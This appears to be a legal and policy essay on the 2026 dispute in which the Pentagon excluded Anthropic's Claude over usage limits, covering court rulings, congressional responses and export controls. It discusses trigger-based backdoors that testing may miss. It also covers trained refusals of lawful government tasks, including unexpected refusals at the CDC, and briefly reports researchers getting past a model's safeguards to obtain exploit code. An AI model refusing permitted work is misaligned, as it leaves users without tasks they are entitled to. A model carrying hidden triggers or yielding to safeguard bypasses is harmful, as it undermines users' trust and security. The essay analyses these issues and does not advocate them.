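If the department had no plans for mass surveillance or autonomous warfare, its best reason for breaking with its main supplier of classified AI over the two prohibitions is that their boundaries are unclear. An analyst searching foreign intelligence may come across thousands of messages written by Americans, which might count as mass surveillance. A drone may keep pursuing a target after losing contact with its operator, which might count as autonomous warfare. Government lawyers would decide such cases under an all-lawful-uses clause, but under Anthropic's terms the company could disagree and claim a breach of contract.

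Anthropic could use the same point against the Pentagon. If the department does not intend to do either thing, it gives up little by promising not to, unless it expects to change its mind or to operate close to the limits. Both sides must have thought the wording could matter, because they let a $200 million agreement collapse over it.

### Michael's memorandum

Hegseth made his formal determination on 3 March, drawing most of his reasons from a four-page memorandum by Michael, who had negotiated against Anthropic. According to the appeals court's description of the memorandum, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael began with Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses and gave several grounds for treating that refusal as a danger to operations as well as a commercial disagreement.

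Michael cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* covers a hearing at which Eric Hamilton, a government lawyer, described the fear that Anthropic, instead of merely raising concerns, "will manipulate the software" so that it does not do what the department expects. This fear is wrong about a copy of Claude already running on a classified network, which the company cannot reach, but sound about the next version, because Anthropic decides how to train it. The department tests each version before approving it and could reject one that had become less cooperative. But tests cover only a sample of tasks, and a department that kept rejecting new versions would be left with an ageing model.

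Drift usually means that a system's performance changes over time. A model with fixed weights does not change by itself, but it can become less accurate as its training data becomes outdated. A replacement version may also respond differently to the same prompt, even if no one intended the change. Both problems are real for military users, but they would exist even if the supplier had accepted every term Hegseth wanted. Drift therefore justifies testing models repeatedly, but it is a poor reason to single out Anthropic.

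The term "hidden backdoor" can mean two different things. One is a secret way for the developer to get into a deployed system. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic has no such access. The other is behaviour that a developer trains into the model and that appears only when a particular trigger occurs. This is hard to rule out by testing because the tester does not know what trigger to try, but the same difficulty applies to any model whose training the Pentagon did not supervise. A usage policy printed in a contract is not evidence of a secret trigger, since a company planning sabotage would have had every reason to accept the all-lawful-uses clause without objecting.

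Michael also objected to a supplier helping to approve what the military does. Anthropic's restrictions were general prohibitions and did not require commanders to clear each mission with the company. That difference narrows when the meaning of a prohibition is disputed. A cautious officer who does not know whether a mission counts as "lethal autonomous warfare" may ask the contractor, the contractor may ask Anthropic, and Anthropic's answer then works much like an approval. This is the most persuasive of Michael's claims because it follows from the contract and does not assume bad faith.

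The last claim, the only one about a particular event, was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote of "material doubts" about whether the company would stop Claude from running. Press reports that Anthropic put into the court record link the episode to Palantir and to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the department had misunderstood.

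The episode gives some support to the fear that Anthropic would seek a role in approving missions, since the company took an interest in a specific one. It gives much less support to the fear of a shutdown, because an executive asked a contractor a question and Anthropic had no technical means of stopping the copy of Claude in use. In the parallel California case, Judge Lin called the department's administrative record for the whole affair "slim".

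### What section 4713 lets the department do

Hegseth relied on two exclusion laws at once. Section 4713, the broader one, lets an agency head keep a supplier out of the agency's information technology. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the agency head must first find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security by reducing a supply chain risk, and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The agency can then refuse contracts to the supplier and bar other contractors from using it as a subcontractor on the agency's work.

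Normally the supplier gets notice and a chance to respond before the decision. If an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the agency head may act first and hear the supplier "as soon as practicable" afterwards. Hegseth used this exception. The supplier can challenge the decision only by petitioning the D.C. Circuit within 60 days.

The exclusion is narrower than Hegseth's public statements implied. He had said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend advised clients before the May argument that this statement had no legal effect and that government lawyers had retreated from it in court. Contractors could still deal with Anthropic, but could not use its products in department work on the systems the law covers.

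Anthropic petitioned the D.C. Circuit on 9 March and asked two days later for a stay, which would have suspended the exclusion during the case. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused the stay on 8 April but agreed to hear the case quickly, with argument on 19 May. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict", a reference to the war with Iran.

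Anthropic had pointed out in its request for a stay that the department wanted the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. If Hegseth believed that Claude might stop working in the middle of an operation, he was accepting months of serious danger during a war. The department could reasonably answer that it had no replacement ready and chose the smaller risk, but that answer makes it harder to argue that the matter was too urgent to give Anthropic a hearing first.

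The department gave Anthropic a chance to respond afterwards, sending it a supplementary notice with supporting documents on 19 March. Anthropic responded, and Hegseth declined on 3 June to reconsider. Anthropic then filed a second petition to protect its right to challenge that decision as well (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), and the court joined the two cases.

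### The ruling of 25 September

Katsas, joined by Rao, rejected all of Anthropic's challenges. The D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems carried a risk of the kind Congress had in mind. Its reasoning began with how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a constitution, a written set of principles that includes balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. Anthropic also disables some abilities, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons. The majority noted that these trained restrictions had "on more than one occasion" stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

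Congress defined a supply chain risk as the danger that "any person" could sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" its design, production or operation. The person must do so in a way that would "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" what the product does. Anthropic argued that the definition was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors. The majority looked to the ordinary meaning of two of the verbs. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that Katsas read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had supported Anthropic in the case.

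Under these meanings, Anthropic arranges and controls the design of a product when it trains Claude. When it trains Claude to decline a task, that design withholds one of the product's functions. Katsas accepted that Anthropic acts "with noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The majority used the same reasoning to reject Anthropic's point that it has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". It said that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in every new version, and that the department cannot rely on AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". In practical terms this is the strongest part of the ruling, because a military that wants current models has to keep accepting new ones from the developer. The developer can therefore decide what each new version will refuse, even though it cannot alter the old one.

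The majority also trusted the secretary's forecast of the consequences, giving the department more deference because the question involved national security. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. The evidence suggests that an unexpected refusal is more likely than a shutdown. The commercial version of Claude unexpectedly refused prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

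Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said at the May argument that if Claude does not meet the department's needs, the department can simply decline to buy it, without a declaration that damages the company's reputation. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, likewise points out that the department chose a rarely used statute when it could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

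Ordinary procurement would not have fully removed Claude, however. Much of the department's access came through other companies' products, so ending its own agreement with Anthropic would have left Claude inside systems that Palantir and others supplied. The department could have asked each prime contractor to replace Claude where it mattered most, but the majority held that Hegseth did not have to do so. It said he could make a "clean break" instead of accepting the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every use by every contractor.

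That answer is persuasive for a contractor's targeting software but less so for its billing department. It also makes the requirement to consider less intrusive measures fairly easy to satisfy, because a total exclusion is nearly always simpler to administer than a partial one.

#### Notice and free speech

The majority held that any error in not giving Anthropic advance notice was harmless. It reasoned that an earlier chance to respond would not have helped, because Anthropic later made its full case to the department and lost. This assumes that an official is as open to persuasion after publicly condemning a company as before. There is some reason to doubt that assumption, because Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "virtue-signaling" in a social media post five days before the company received formal notice.

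To prove retaliation in its free-speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took serious action against it, and that the speech caused the action. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage in which Katsas accepted the first two points and rejected the third. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department kept working with it throughout 2024 and 2025 and signed the July 2025 agreement. The department also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long article in January 2026 calling for safeguards on AI weapons in democracies. Hegseth acted only when the company refused the contract term.

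This chronology is good evidence that Anthropic's general views on AI safety did not provoke the exclusion. It is weaker evidence about late February, because Amodei's public statement of 26 February was both a refusal of a contract term and advocacy. Had Anthropic refused in private, the department might have dropped it as a supplier without imposing the heavier sanction. In California, Lin took the view that the public refusal led to the heavier sanction, citing a complaint in the department's own records about Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press". The two courts applied different laws on the question of risk, and Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower section 3252. But they disagreed about retaliation after considering much the same events.

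### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson dissented because she read section 4713 as not authorising the exclusion, so she saw no need to decide the free-speech claim. She interpreted "manipulate" in light of the words around it. In her view, someone who sabotages a product or "maliciously" adds an unwanted function is secretly acting against the customer, and "otherwise manipulate" covers similar conduct. She concluded that Congress meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", and found support in the law's legislative history.

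Henderson thought the law was never meant to reach a company that writes its restrictions into a contract and tells the customer about them, which she called "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions." She said the majority's reading would give whichever company replaced Anthropic this choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat."

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, agrees with her on method, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The law's history supports them. Congress passed it in 2018, when its main worries about government technology were Russian antivirus software and Chinese telecommunications equipment.

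The text is more evenly balanced. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, which suggests that it did not mean to require malice for the others. It also wrote "any person" in section 4713, where section 3252 has "adversary". But the majority's definitions cover a great deal of ordinary engineering. They include any product designed to decline a function, such as a firewall that blocks certain traffic or any frontier model, since every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If the definition covers all of these, it does little to identify a risk, and the main limits on the secretary are the required findings that the action is necessary and that there is no less intrusive alternative. The majority reviewed both findings with deference. Henderson's reading keeps a limit in the definition itself, where judges are better placed to enforce it.

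Her reading also has a drawback. If a supplier openly reserved the right to withdraw a product from a war it disapproved of, section 4713 would give the department no power to act, even though the danger to soldiers would be the same as if the supplier had hidden its intention. The department would have to use ordinary purchasing rules or ask Congress for a new law.

Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said that Hegseth had skipped a hearing that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit decisions. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit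 Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company warned of American firms being punished for refusing Pentagon demands. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would grant it. The exclusion stays in force until a court rules otherwise.

### Why the department did not look to Congress

Gottheimer wanted answers from Anthropic because he thought better security would make Claude safer to rely on. Answers would not have solved Hegseth's problem, because even after a thorough hearing Anthropic would have kept the same contract rights and still decided how to train the next Claude. Hegseth needed the company to give up its restrictions or a different supplier to replace it, and he could pursue both through procurement without waiting for a committee.

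One can also object in principle to questioning the company, because asking a chief executive which military uses of AI are acceptable treats the executive as a participant in a decision that the department believes belongs to the government. On this argument, the committee should instead question Hegseth, who can say what the military does with the model and which laws he thinks apply, and Congress should set any limits by statute. That leaves Congress with more to do, because an all-lawful-uses clause contains only the limits that lawmakers have put into the law.

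The Pentagon's objection does not apply to every question Congress might ask a developer. Congress can ask Anthropic how it guards its model weights, which only Anthropic can explain, without giving the company any say over missions. Someone could agree with Hegseth about the contract and also with Gottheimer about security.

The two remedies also address different parts of the risk. The classified-network agreements of May 2026 allow "lawful operational use", which settles who would win a contract dispute but not how the model will respond to an analyst's prompt. A developer can accept the clause in good faith and still deliver a model that refuses a lawful task because its training made it too cautious. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on this kind of trained refusal to find that Claude was a risk.

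Excluding Anthropic replaces Claude's refusals with those of OpenAI's, Google's and SpaceX's models. The department is better off if those companies will correct refusals when the department complains, and their acceptance of the clause is some evidence that they will. To hold them to that, the department would need contract terms on how quickly a supplier must fix a refusal, and it would need to test each new version before commanders rely on it.

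## The argument that government power over AI suppliers needs limits

A department that can exclude a supplier for refusing one contract term can use the same power to win other concessions, including the supplier's silence about how the department uses its product. Critics of Anthropic's exclusion therefore want Congress to watch how the executive branch treats AI companies, as well as how the companies behave.

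Congress has a good reason not to rely on the courts to limit the government's power over AI suppliers. A judge hears a case only when a company is willing to sue the government, its customer, and if the company gives in quietly, the courts have nothing to review. Congress can ask officials for their reasons without waiting for a lawsuit. It can also decide what the armed forces may do with AI, so that less depends on what a company will agree to.

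### Judge Lin's ruling

The best evidence for this view is Judge Rita Lin's ruling of 27 August 2026 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Lin reviewed Trump's order to federal agencies, Hegseth's announcement on the same day and the formal designation of 3 March under section 3252. She decided nearly every claim in Anthropic's favour.

Lin thought the government's record was slim because its whole rationale came from Michael's memorandum, which he dated Monday 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth had acted. Reasons written after a decision can still be good ones, but the government abandoned much of the memorandum in court. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new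 versions. By the time Lin ruled, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left the department's distrust of Anthropic as the only reason for treating the company differently.

Two of Michael's other complaints were also weaker than they first appeared. He had written that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later traced this to a meeting on 4 December where, by his account, the company's leaders said the department would have to call them for an exception to one of their limits. A commander could reasonably dislike having to call, but Anthropic was offering to relax a prohibition, not asking to clear every mission. Michael had also cited an executive's question about the use of Claude in an operation abroad, but Amodei had told the department before 27 February that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

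#### Retaliation

Once Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions, the government had to show that it would have taken the same actions without that speech.

Her direct evidence of the motive was that Michael had listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons its risk level had risen. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, and nobody in the government had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." An official who expected Anthropic to commit sabotage would be unlikely to try to finish a contract with it. According to news reports in the court file, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos by April.

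The government's best answer is that Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal. Hegseth said he would carry out the threat if Anthropic rejected the all-lawful-uses clause. Lin read "strong-arm", a word that both Trump and Hegseth used, as a complaint about public pressure, although Trump's post linked it to Anthropic's terms of service. This evidence suggests that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term was at least part of the reason for the designation.

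Lin replied that press coverage of the dispute, and Amodei's essay and newspaper interview, came before the threat. She also drew on the government lawyers' argument that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever its contract allowed. If that was the fear, signing the contract would not have removed it, so the refusal to sign cannot fully explain the designation. This is a good argument that the government's stated reason was incomplete, but it does not prove that speech was the missing part. Lin had to rely on the wording of the posts and the memorandum for that point.

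#### Due process

The Fifth Amendment normally requires the government to give a company notice and a chance to respond before damaging its reputation and taking away a legal right, in this case the right to compete for federal work. In an emergency, the chance to respond can come afterwards. Lin found no emergency, because the department tests each version of Claude and decides when to install it.

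Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese company that the department had labelled a Chinese military company. The appeals court held that the government should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it reply before labelling it. Lin saw no reason to give an American company less protection than Hesai was due.

Advance notice would probably have helped, too. Michael mainly feared that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, and the company could have explained straight away that it had no way to do so. This is the most persuasive part of the ruling because it does not depend on anyone's motives. Even an official acting in good faith would have made a better decision after hearing from Anthropic.

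#### The meaning of "adversary"

Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" it. Congress created the power in 2010, worried that a globalised technology industry had exposed military networks to attack. In its 2012 instructions, the Defense Department described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

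Lin did not rule out that an American company could be an adversary, but she held that the law is aimed at covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly and put them in a contract. A supplier doesn't become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or insisting stubbornly on its terms. She reasoned that if the secretary's distrust were enough, Congress's limits on the power would have no effect.

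The department had also skipped steps that Congress and its own regulations required. Hegseth's notices to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures. Instead of the required risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, he used one by Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. Michael said his office had taken over such assessments for AI in a reorganisation.

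The government argued that these errors were harmless. Lin answered that Congress's failure to ask for more information did not show what it would have done with a proper explanation. This reasoning is fair to Anthropic but does not reflect well on the committees, which could have demanded the missing discussion as soon as the notices arrived.

#### The ban on unrelated business

Taken literally, Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity with Anthropic" would have stopped a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for its payroll. The government conceded that no statute allowed this. Its lawyers asked Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant what he wrote, but they refused to agree to an order against the ban. Lin struck down the ban, noting that the department could otherwise enforce it quietly by denying new contracts to firms that ignored it.

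Partly because of the ban, the dispute was much more serious for Anthropic than the loss of an agreement worth up to $200 million. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the government's actions. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### What Lin left to the government

Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The department could lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic and move to a rival. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using its products. She also ruled in favor of agencies that had taken no part in the removal and, on one claim, of five that had taken only interim steps. Her ruling restricts how and why the government may punish a supplier, but does not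 give any supplier a right to be hired.

Lin pointed out that Michael's memorandum had not raised the problem of removing Claude from other companies' products, and cited a rule that limits subcontracts with companies the government has suspended or debarred. The rule does not fully solve the problem, because it would apply only if the government took separate action against Anthropic or the company agreed to be excluded. It also exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include some versions of Claude.

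### Why the appeals court reached a different result

Lin's ruling did not bind the D.C. Circuit, which alone can review exclusions under section 4713 and upheld this one four weeks later.

The wording of the two statutes explains much of the difference. Under the appeals court majority's reading of section 4713, a company can "manipulate" a product by openly training its model to refuse certain tasks, but doing so does not make it the "adversary" that section 3252 requires.

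The courts were also reviewing different actions. Lin reviewed Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on unrelated business, while the appeals court reviewed only the exclusion from the department's supply chain. A measure covering the whole government and the private dealings of every defence contractor is hard to explain as a purchasing decision, which makes it easier to infer punishment. This may partly explain why the courts disagreed about retaliation.

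Lin and the appeals court do disagree about notice. The appeals court treated any error as harmless, but Lin followed the Hesai decision and refused to presume that an earlier hearing would have changed nothing. Her view is more convincing here, because Hegseth had ended his 27 February announcement with "This decision is final."

Together, the rulings allow Anthropic to sell to other agencies but let the department keep Claude out of its own systems and the contracts that serve them. Bot Mutiny cites a WIRED report that appeals in both cases could last for years.

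### The appeals to Congress

On 5 March, two days after the designation, 35 people wrote to the leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services committees (Foundation for American Innovation, *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic*, 2026). The signatories included former CIA director Michael Hayden, three former secretaries of the Navy or Air Force, and the heads of groups as far apart politically as the free-market R Street Institute and Public Citizen. They called the use of section 3252 against an American company a "category error" and warned that firms would now see "existential retaliation" as a risk of government work.

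They asked Congress to investigate the designation and to consider reserving such measures for foreign threats. They also asked for laws on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, because they thought Congress should set the limits, "not the outcome of a contract dispute". The letter mentioned only section 3252, and reforming that law alone would have left the department free to exclude Anthropic under section 4713, which it did.

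Four technology trade associations described the effect on other suppliers in a brief to the D.C. Circuit, TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). They argued that the department had turned a dispute over commercial terms into a finding of security risk and had ignored the 30-day notice that section 4713 normally requires. A determination under that law can cover anything a contractor uses to perform the contract. Many of the associations' members had built Claude into their products or used it to help create them, and had to work out whether to re-engineer those products. They had spent weeks trying to interpret social media posts and shifting official statements.

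The associations represent companies that would benefit from any rule making suppliers harder to exclude, but their account of the costs is still useful because their members were bearing those costs. Their prediction that technology firms would reconsider selling to the government looks less accurate, since nine days after they filed the brief, the department announced that eight companies had accepted its terms for classified networks. The greater danger may be that suppliers keep selling to the government and stop objecting, which is also harder for a court or a committee to see.

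#### Jacobs and Duffy

On the day of the letter, Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, questioned Michael Duffy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, at a House Armed Services Committee hearing. According to Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on Anthropic blacklist and AI procurement rules* (2026), an AI-written summary of the hearing, Jacobs said Congress had designed the power for use against foreign adversaries such as Huawei. She asked whether the department had considered narrower measures, such as cancelling the contract or issuing new purchasing guidance.

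Duffy, who said officials had consulted him before the designation, defended the decision. He argued that AI services' need for continual updates from the company creates unusual vulnerabilities, so the department needs suppliers it can trust. The D.C. Circuit later accepted much the same point about new versions. But Duffy's argument applies to every AI developer, and it left Jacobs's question about narrower measures unanswered. By asking what section 3252 required, Jacobs had found one of the main weaknesses in the government's case nearly six months before Lin ruled on it.

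Jacobs also pointed out that OpenAI had obtained a classified agreement with similar restrictions and had said publicly that the department should not designate Anthropic. She called it "retaliation" to treat two suppliers differently over the same terms. This argument is weaker, because the two companies may not have insisted on the same terms. Duffy replied that other suppliers had offered their services without Anthropic's contractual limits, and Amodei had reportedly told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". The text of the agreements, which Warren requested in July, would help settle the question. Duffy promised the committee further information, and the hearing ended without a vote.

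Warren also called the blacklisting of Anthropic "retaliation" in her letter of 23 March, according to eWeek's *Warren Calls Anthropic Blacklist ‘Retaliation’ Ahead of Key Pentagon Hearing* (2026). At a subcommittee hearing, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, asked Emil Michael why the department had called Anthropic a security risk while troops were using Claude in combat against Iran. Kelly complained that the department's leaders had "branded" anyone who questioned them, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Kelly.

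Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, went further and tried to change the law. *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon’s Misguided AI Posture* (2026), from his office, describes his amendment of 4 March, which would have barred the department from retaliating against developers that put safeguards on high-risk technology. The amendment failed in committee. Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* records one objection, that Congress had not yet worked out what to do about AI. That is a reasonable argument against a hurried amendment, but until Congress decides, the department and its suppliers will keep settling the limits between themselves.

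### Putting the limits in statute

During the contract talks, Amodei told Michael that AI changes what is possible in surveillance of Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address". If so, an all-lawful-uses clause permits uses that lawmakers never considered. That is a strong reason for Congress to update the law, though not necessarily for a company to set its own limits in the meantime.

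A company's terms are also a poor substitute for a statute. A commentator in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, approved of Anthropic's decision to restrict its products but doubted that it had drawn the right lines or made their meaning clear. Countries have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. When the department replaces a supplier, that supplier's limits no longer apply.

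On 2 June 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would limit how the Defense Department uses any supplier's models. The bill would bar the department from using AI to select targets for nuclear weapons or to launch or detonate them. Its other main restrictions cover the two subjects on which the talks with Anthropic failed.

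The bill would bar the department from using AI to analyse information about Americans in the United States to track their movements, map their contacts, give them a threat score or build a file on them. It makes exceptions for cybersecurity, specific and credible threats to the department's people or facilities, and cases where the person consents. The department also could not use AI on purchased or leaked data mainly to get around existing legal protections.

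These rules are clearer than a ban on "mass surveillance". An analyst searching foreign intelligence would not break the rules just by coming across thousands of Americans' messages, but generally would by asking a model to profile one of the writers, if that person was in the United States. The bill therefore protects a single person as well as the population at large, which makes it stricter than Anthropic's policy in one respect.

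The bill's weapons provisions would ban systems that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, with a few exceptions. The military could still use supervised autonomous defences against incoming attacks on bases, ships and other crewed platforms, provided they target objects, not people. A drone that kept pursuing a target chosen by its operator would count as semi-autonomous and could be legal, but one that lost contact and chose a new target would normally be banned. The department would have to put permitted systems through legal review and realistic testing, and send Congress a certification 30 days before fielding them.

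The department could ask Congress to approve a weapon outside these exceptions. Both chambers would have to pass a joint resolution naming the weapon and its missions, and the permission would expire after three years. For other high-risk uses, including intelligence support for lethal targeting, a senior official would have to approve deployment in writing. The department would normally notify the Armed Services committees 15 days beforehand and identify the people accountable for the system's use.

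The bill covers only the Defense Department, so it would not stop the FBI from using the same model in ways the bill forbids. It sets no penalty for breaking its limits, and enforcement would depend heavily on what the department recorded and told Congress. Separate provisions would require developers to report security incidents. The Senate sent the bill to its Armed Services Committee.

### The reply that a company may decline but not decide

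Defenders of the department answer that Anthropic was always free not to work with it. Senator Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, said before the February deadline that "there are other sources" if the company did not want to go along, according to Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026). On this view, a supplier may refuse work on principle but may not accept it and then tell the military how to fight.

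Anthropic accepted much of this. In his statement of 26 February Amodei said that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" when they met on 24 February and said he had many other vendors. Both sides could have ended the relationship there. Wicker's point is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, but it does not justify penalising a company for declining, and it counts against banning that company's unrelated business.

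The reply is stronger against Anthropic's position before the break, when the company wanted to keep both the work and its limits. As long as the department had no alternative to Claude in its classified cloud, those limits worked almost like rules for the whole department, although nobody had voted for them. A second supplier would have weakened that effect without any finding that Anthropic was a security risk.

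A law like S. 4656 would deal with the objection more directly, because the limits would come from Congress and apply to any model the department bought. Hegseth might still dislike them, but he could no longer complain that unelected executives had imposed them. Anthropic could ask for stricter terms than the law required, and the department could refuse and buy from another company.

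## The argument that cutting off a developer weakens the national AI position

Some lawmakers, trade associations and analysts argue that the government damaged the country by cutting off Anthropic, regardless of who was right about the contract. Representatives George Whitesides and Chrissy Houlahan say the military loses capability when it bars a leading model. Buying from another company solves the department's problem only if that company's model is good enough. Industry groups warn that American AI companies will lose customers and trust. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a foreign-policy think tank, and five Democratic senators fear that China will benefit from American companies' losses.

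One of these claims can be true while the others are false. The military could lose a valuable tool while the developer's sales rise, and a customer who switches from Claude to ChatGPT is no loss to the United States because both are made by American companies.

The government has also cut Anthropic off in two ways. The Defense Department's exclusion keeps Claude out of the military's systems, and an appeals court upheld it in September, Reuters reported. The Commerce Department's export controls of June 2026 covered only two models, but they led Anthropic to withdraw both from all customers worldwide. Some American organisations regained access to one model after two weeks, and the other returned after nearly three.

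### Cyber defence and the Whitesides–Houlahan letter

Whitesides and Houlahan wrote to Hegseth in April, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. It had also found flaws in Linux, which Defense Department systems use, that could give an attacker complete control of a machine. Microsoft, Cisco and other companies were already using Mythos to find and repair flaws like these. The two members complained that the supply chain designation kept the department from using Mythos to test its own systems.

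They asked Hegseth whether the department had checked that the flaws Mythos found in its software were fixed, and whether it had taken part in Anthropic's talks with other agencies. They also asked when the department expected adversaries to have similar hacking tools, and how it would keep its purchasing rules from giving an advantage to adversaries who face no such limits. Finally, they asked whether it had formally assessed how much the designation harmed national security, which would do more to resolve the dispute than either side's public statements.

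The military probably got part of the benefit anyway. When a company fixes a flaw in Linux or Windows, the department can install the fix like any other user. InfoQ (2026) reported in June that Mythos had found 23,019 issues, including 6,202 of high or critical severity. The loss is greater for software that only the military uses, because outside companies have no reason to check it.

The designation also did not keep Mythos out of the entire department, since the National Security Agency was using it by April. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the military was broadening its use of Anthropic's tools while government lawyers argued in court that they were a threat. According to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), the White House was also discussing wider federal use of the model with the company. These exceptions make the loss smaller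 than Whitesides and Houlahan feared. They also support the two members' main point, because officials would probably not have accepted the embarrassment for a tool they could easily replace.

### Interrupted work and the gap between models

Most of the evidence of interrupted work comes from Reuters interviews conducted in March and published by Air Force Times (2026). A Pentagon official said staff were sometimes searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, a job Claude used to do. Developers were losing Claude Code and the agents they had built to sift data. One contractor said Claude "is the best" and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. The interviews took place during the switch, when any change of software is most disruptive, and most of the people spoke anonymously. None estimated the hours lost or named an operation that had suffered.

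In February, a defence official conceded to Axios that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government uses (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). The admission is more credible because the official was criticising Anthropic at the time. But "just behind" describes a small gap, and the official spoke before the May agreements brought rival models onto classified networks.

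Some contractors already had alternatives. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models, although the company also had good reason to reassure its main customer. Neither Lockheed nor the people Reuters interviewed provided a test comparing Claude with its replacements on the same military task, so the claim that the military has permanently lost capability is still a prediction.

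### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon alerted the government.

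The Commerce Department's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, by which the department tells a company that it needs a licence to export a particular product. Anthropic now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Legal commentators called the directive the first use of export controls against access to a running model, as opposed to chips or model weights.

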